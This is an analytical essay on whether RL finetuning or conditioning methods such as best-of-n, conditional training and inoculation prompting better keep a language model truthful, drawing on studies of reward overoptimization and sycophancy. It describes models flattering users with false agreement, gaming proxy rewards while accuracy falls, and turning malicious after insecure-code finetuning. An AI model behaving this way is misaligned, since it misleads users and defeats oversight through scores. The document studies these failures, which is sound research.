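Sharpening is the optimum of a KL-penalised objective in which the reward is the model's own log-probability and β is 1/3. It improves truthfulness only where the model's most likely answer is true. In the Belphin example, sharpening would raise the probability of the most common answer, which is false, from 50% to 87%.

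*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) found that sharpening does not account for most of what RL adds. On the math problems in MATH-500, sharpening raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%. On 120 harder competition problems, RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%, while sharpening brought no consistent gain. Sharpening fell short partly because the sampler left more of the long solutions unfinished or stuck in repetition.

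The starting model then wrote the solutions, with the RL-trained model's top-ranked token substituted wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on the competition problems. RL had directly changed few token choices, but those changes altered the rest of the solution.

The same experiment allows a rough check on whether this RL run only reweighted the starting model's answers by correctness. The RL-trained model consistently opened with "Alright", while the starting model's openings were nearly all different. Forcing the starting model to open with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, so by Bayes' rule, conditioning on correct answers should make that opening only about 1.3 times as common. RL made it nearly universal, a much larger increase than its link with correctness would explain.

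Zhang and colleagues tested the model on problems it had not trained on, so the comparison isn't exact. But the concentration on one opening resembles what Zhao and colleagues found, where answers concentrated on a single solution format, sometimes the less accurate one. These experiments rewarded correct answers, not persuasion. If persuasion training also concentrates answers on a single style, the model's truthfulness will depend on how truthful that style is. The style may be more or less truthful than equally persuasive answers from the starting model are on average.

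## Does conditioning preserve truthfulness better in experiments?

In theory, RL with a KL penalty and best-of-n both reweight the starting model's answers by score, so neither changes the truthfulness of answers with a given score. Real training may do more than reweight, and experiments that apply both methods to the same reward can show whether RL reduces truthfulness more in practice. The result depends partly on what the researchers hold equal between the methods.

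### What to hold equal

Researchers can compare RL finetuning and conditioning at matched proxy reward, KL divergence or compute. Matching proxy reward comes closest to the 2022 question, because it shows which method gives truer answers at the same level of persuasiveness or approval. Matching KL divergence shows which method gains more for the same movement away from the starting model.

Whether RL or best-of-148 uses less compute depends on how much people use the model. Suppose RL training takes as much compute as writing 10 million answers. Best-of-148 writes 147 extra drafts for each answer it delivers, so it uses more compute than RL after about 68,000 answers.

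*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, shows how much the choice matters. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT instead. They treated its scores, which they called the *gold reward*, as the true quality of an answer. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

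With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

RL: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and between proxy reward models. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it still predicted the results when they tested it with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

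The table uses invented constants (α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 for RL).

| KL divergence | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 nats | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 nats | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 nats | 0.00 | 1.01 |

Best-of-n gives a higher gold reward than RL at a KL divergence of 4 nats, and RL gives a higher one at 9 nats, although their peak gold rewards are almost the same. The formulas also show that RL deteriorates more slowly. Its gold reward falls back to the starting model's level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n.

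In the experiments, RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. At equal proxy reward, though, the two methods had similar gold rewards. RL's gold reward was somewhat lower at first but later peaked higher. This is evidence against a large general advantage for conditioning. If RL had mainly strengthened whatever fooled the proxy, as in the three-part model, its gold reward should have been much lower than best-of-n's at the same proxy reward.

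Adding a KL penalty didn't help much either. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons did raise the gold reward and reduce its later decline.

The RL formula also fits methods such as DPO, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

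Both papers measured the gap between one judge's approval and another's. The gold reward model was trained on human ratings, so a convincing falsehood could score well on both the proxy and the gold model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between what people label as good and what they want.

### Sycophancy under both methods

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured sycophancy, which is closer to a measure of truthfulness. They tracked three kinds of it as they optimised against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

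*Feedback sycophancy* is the tendency to judge an argument more favourably when the user likes it. *Answer sycophancy* is the change in a model's accuracy when the user suggests an answer. The researchers measured *mimicry sycophancy* by asking about famous poems but naming the wrong poet, then counting how often the model repeated the mistake without correcting it.

For best-of-n, they drew 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the reward model to pick the best of n answers, with n up to 32. They also tested Claude 2 at successive points in its RL finetuning.

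| Kind of sycophancy | As n increased in best-of-n | As RL finetuning continued |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | Did not rise |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose |

The rise in feedback sycophancy under best-of-n comes from the researchers' online summary, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*.

Answer and mimicry sycophancy both involve factual mistakes. Best-of-n reduced both, while RL made mimicry worse, so conditioning looks better for truthfulness on these measures. But the two methods started from different models, and the researchers did not match them on proxy reward or KL divergence. Choosing the best of 32 answers moves a model only about 2.5 nats from its starting point, and RL often moves it much further. Best-of-n might have increased mimicry too if it had chosen from far more answers.

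The reward model's mixed preferences may explain why some kinds of sycophancy rose and others fell. Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, which was part of this reward model's training data. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but people also favoured truthful answers. Optimising the same reward can therefore encourage a model to agree with the user on one kind of prompt and correct them on another.

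The researchers also made the reward model less sycophantic without retraining it. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n sampling consistently gave less sycophantic answers with this modified reward model than with the original. The selection method was the same, so the improvement came entirely from the change in how answers were scored.

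In another experiment, the researchers prompted a model to agree with users and sampled 4,096 answers to each of 266 common misconceptions. They left the model's weights unchanged and used Claude 2's reward model to select the highest-scoring answer. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect scorer that always preferred a true answer would still have selected a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because none of the sampled answers corrected the user. So for about half of these misconceptions, the model gave at least one true answer, but the reward model scored a false one highest.

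The reward model scored the most convincing sycophantic answers above brief corrections for 95% of the misconceptions. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answers still scored higher 45% of the time. People without internet access or any other way to check the facts also generally preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

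Claude 2 was already sycophantic when RL began, so RL cannot have caused all of its sycophancy. How early sycophancy appears is disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found it in pretrained models, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's models. If a starting model already tends to agree with users, conditioning on a score that favours agreement will bring out that tendency.

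Correcting the reward can help with conditioning as well as with RL. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), cited by Shapira and colleagues, subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-n then selected fewer sycophantic answers.

### When more selection lowers accuracy

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the selected answers' scores kept rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained with RL against a lone judge also became more accurate at first and then less so. Best-of-n can therefore lower accuracy while raising scores, even though it doesn't change the model's weights.

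A reward model that is accurate on most answers can still fail here, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of the few answers it scores far too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

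Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on every method that only draws answers from a starting model and scores them. They compare the selected answers with those of an ideal model. For each of the ideal model's answers, they divide the ideal model's probability by the starting model's, and they call the average ratio C. If the ideal model always gives one correct answer that the starting model gives 1% of the time, C is 100. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reward model on the starting model's answers. There are then cases in which any selection method falls short of the ideal by at least

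¼ × √C × ε.

With C = 100 and ε = 0.04, the shortfall is 0.1, or 10 percentage points if a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the starting model answers correctly only 0.16% of the time, C is 625 and the shortfall rises to 25 points. Conditioning can find a true answer that the starting model rarely gives, but it needs a more accurate score to do so reliably.

Huang and colleagues' selection method, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes large increases in an answer's probability. If an answer becomes 100 times as likely, a KL penalty grows only with log 100, or about 4.6, while theirs is based on the ratio itself. This makes it much harder for a few overrated answers to dominate the selection. In their GSM8K experiments, accuracy did not decline as the number of samples increased. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses a different cautious selection rule, and its accuracy kept improving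 with more samples.

Khalaf and colleagues instead use *soft best-of-n*, which draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, every answer has an equal chance. As λ increases, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

To test this, they took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy reward misleading only for the highest-scoring 5%. With the best λ, soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. It had similar benefits in some tests with proxy reward models trained on another reward model's preferences. When the proxy was misleading from the start, ignoring it and using the starting model worked best.

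Finding the best λ or n requires a sample of answers with known true rewards. For truthfulness, someone has to fact-check that sample before deployment, which takes much less work than checking every answer.

Khalaf and colleagues also claim to prove that the true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases, whatever the relationship between the proxy and the truth. This would make the best n easy to find, but the claim is too strong. Suppose an answer is true if its score is in the lower half of the starting model's scores or between the 70th and 99th percentiles, and false otherwise. The chance that best-of-n returns a true answer is

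0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ.

Truthfulness is 79% for n = 1, 74% for n = 2, 88% for n = 10 and 37% for n = 100, so it changes direction twice. A developer who stopped when truthfulness first fell would miss the best setting. The claim holds for best-of-n if truthfulness changes direction at most once as the score increases, which may often be true. Checking several widely spaced values of n is safer than assuming that it is.

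### Asking for a high score

Best-of-n needs many drafts for each answer. Conditional training avoids this by labelling the training text with its score, so that the developer can later ask the model for high-scoring text. The simplest version puts a "good" tag before each text or sentence that scores above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. The developer then includes the "good" tag in the prompt.

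This procedure lets the model learn language and facts from text tagged "bad", which a filter would throw away. With enough data and capacity, a model asked for "good" text would write text with the same distribution as the training text tagged "good". In the Belphin example, suppose the training text consists of the starting model's answers, and answers that score at least 1 are tagged "good". Requesting "good" would then give a true answer 60% of the time, the same as filtering with a threshold of 1, but with only one draft per answer.

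In experiments on pretraining, Korbak found that conditional training produced better-aligned models than the other methods he tried for using human preferences. The models were also more robust to attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Using feedback from the beginning tended to work better than adding it only in supervised finetuning. The tests concerned toxic language, private data and code style, so they don't show whether conditional training keeps a model truthful. They also don't show how it compares with RLHF.

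Truth may be harder to learn from a tag than any of these properties because, unlike an insult or badly formatted code, it depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a city has two million inhabitants. If reliable writers in the training data use a formal style, a model can partly satisfy the "good" tag by writing formally. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on true and false statements picked up a political lean in a similar way.

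Like the instruction to be accurate in the conspiracy experiments, the tag also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

### Asking for persuasion, accuracy or both

A developer can label each text separately for persuasiveness and accuracy, then request any combination of the two. The accuracy label can separate true and false texts that are equally persuasive, which reweighting by persuasiveness alone cannot do.

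Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training texts are persuasive, but only 100 of those are accurate. Of the 9,000 unpersuasive texts, 6,000 are accurate. The table is for a model that learns to reproduce each group perfectly. The last column shows what happens if one in ten accuracy labels is wrong.

| Request | Persuasive | Accurate, perfect labels | Accurate, 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 61% | 61% |
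| High persuasiveness | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| High accuracy | 2–3% | 100% | 93% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Requesting only persuasiveness makes the model much less truthful, because persuasive text in this collection is usually false. When asked only for accuracy, the model gives true answers that persuade almost nobody. With perfect labels, requesting both produces answers that are true and persuasive.

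When the labels are noisy, asking for text that is both persuasive and accurate works much less well than asking only for accuracy. The labels correctly mark 90 of the 100 persuasive, accurate texts as accurate, but they also mark 90 of the 900 persuasive falsehoods as accurate, so half of the texts with both labels are false. The same error rate does little harm when accurate texts are common, because mislabelled falsehoods then make up only 7% of the texts marked accurate.

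A fact-checker may also be more likely to pass a false claim when the argument for it is convincing. More than 90 of the 900 persuasive falsehoods would then be labeled true. If the error rate for these texts were 30%, 270 falsehoods would be labeled true alongside the 90 true texts, and only 25% of the model's answers would be accurate.

Even with perfect labels, having few examples of texts that are both persuasive and accurate can be a problem. A model may learn a good deal about persuasion from 1,000 texts and about accuracy from 6,100, but it has only 100 examples of the two together. If it had none, it would have to generalize from texts with one property or the other. It might succeed, or it might mostly follow whichever label had the stronger influence in training.

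The developer can write more examples of the rare combination, or use best-of-n with a fact-checker to find them among the model's own outputs. Checking the persuasive texts twice would also help. If the second check also errs 10% of the time, independently of the first, 81 true texts and 9 false ones pass both checks, so the share of selected texts that are true rises from 50% to 90%.

### High scores that came from luck

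An answer can score well by luck, and a model trained on such scores can learn to take bad risks. Suppose people ask a model for birthdays it doesn't know, and a developer scores its answers with the three-valued reward from *TruthRL*. The training data contain 500 guesses and 500 abstentions, and 10% of the guesses are correct.

| Answer | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, correct | 50 | 1 |
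| Guess, wrong | 450 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | 500 | 0 |

If a developer asks a conditionally trained model for a score of 1, the model will guess every time, because every example with that label is a guess. On new questions, only 10% of the guesses will be right, so the average score will be −0.8. Requesting a score of 0 would work better. RL would train the model to decline, because it favors the choice with the higher average score.

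Best-of-n avoids this mistake if the scorer can check the date. With 10 drafts per question from a model that guesses half the time, it would return the correct date on 40% of questions and decline nearly all the others. The conditionally trained model has no such check when it is used. It is prompted for a successful guess but has no information about which guess will succeed.

Luck can also affect persuasion, since the same argument may convince one listener and not another. Suppose 10% of a model's arguments are careful and persuade 60% of listeners, while the other 90% are wild claims that persuade 20%. If each argument meets one listener, 6% of all arguments are careful and succeed, and 18% are wild claims that succeed. A model trained to imitate the successes would therefore make wild claims 75% of the time, down from 90%. RL could learn to use only careful arguments, because they succeed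 three times as often. In this example, RL would be more persuasive and more truthful than conditioning.

The developer can correct for luck by labelling each text with the average score of similar texts. All the guesses about birthdays would then have the label −0.8, and the model would decline to guess when asked for the highest available score. For persuasion, testing each argument on many listeners would separate the careful arguments from the wild claims, but it would be more expensive, and averages over a few listeners would still contain some luck.

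### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait as its default behaviour. The developer uses the training prompt to instruct the model to show the trait, then removes that instruction after training. In conditional training, the label instead varies with each text's score.

*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025) tested this on sycophancy. The researchers finetuned Gemma 2B Instruct, a small chat model, on problems about greatest common divisors. In every example, the user proposed a correct solution. The training data therefore contained no false agreement, but the model could still learn to confirm whatever the user said.

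The researchers then repeated the training with added instructions, such as statements that the user was correct. Most of these instructions made the finished model less likely to confirm a wrong solution, both on divisor problems and on other tasks. Unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" worked poorly. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong solutions. The instruction apparently has to match the kind of sycophancy the developer wants to prevent.

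A simple calculation shows why conditioning could work. In ordinary supervised training, each example pushes the model towards a behaviour in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that behaviour. Suppose the model would agree with the user 20% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. The push towards agreement is then eight times as strong without the instruction (0.8) as with it (0.1). Because the instruction already accounts for most of the agreement, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

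If this explanation is right, an instruction that doesn't bring out the trait should give little protection. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the technique works better when the instruction brings out the trait more strongly. In its own tests, some instructions often failed to produce the intended harmful behaviour, perhaps because the model refused. The researchers tried ten other wordings and kept the most effective, which told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor".

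The trait can also return after training. Finetuning on insecure code can make a model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations, and a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), studied models trained this way. Models instructed to be malicious and evil during this finetuning rarely behaved maliciously by default afterwards. But a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and prompts about writing code, even "You write secure code", did so to some extent.

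A developer could try the same approach with persuasion by telling the model during training to use any claim that works, true or false, and leaving out that instruction afterwards. If it worked, the model would keep the persuasive skills that don't depend on falsehoods. But a user who later asked for the most convincing case possible might get false claims again, since that request resembles the training instruction. These experiments also finetuned models on fixed examples. In RL, an instruction that permits false claims would make them more common in the model's attempts, so training would have more false claims to reward.

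### Measuring truth and persuasion together

None of these experiments compared RL and conditioning on both truthfulness and belief change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the two methods on approval, and Sharma and colleagues compared them on sycophancy. Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of selected answers, but not whether anyone believed them. The experiments on persuasive political conversations measured both truthfulness and belief change when a program selected among 12 or more replies, but did not train the same models with RL for comparison.

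Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest a test that could fill part of this gap. A researcher would train a model to accept a target proxy score, request a range of scores, and plot the model's gold reward at each proxy score. The researcher could instead plot the share of true claims against belief change, and include best-of-n and RL models built from the same starting model. The plot would show which method is most truthful at each level of belief change.

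The test would need to be large because the differences may be small. In the political conversations, selection lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points. A researcher would have to check about 6,300 independent claims for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 81% to 79%. Claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so the number needed would be higher.
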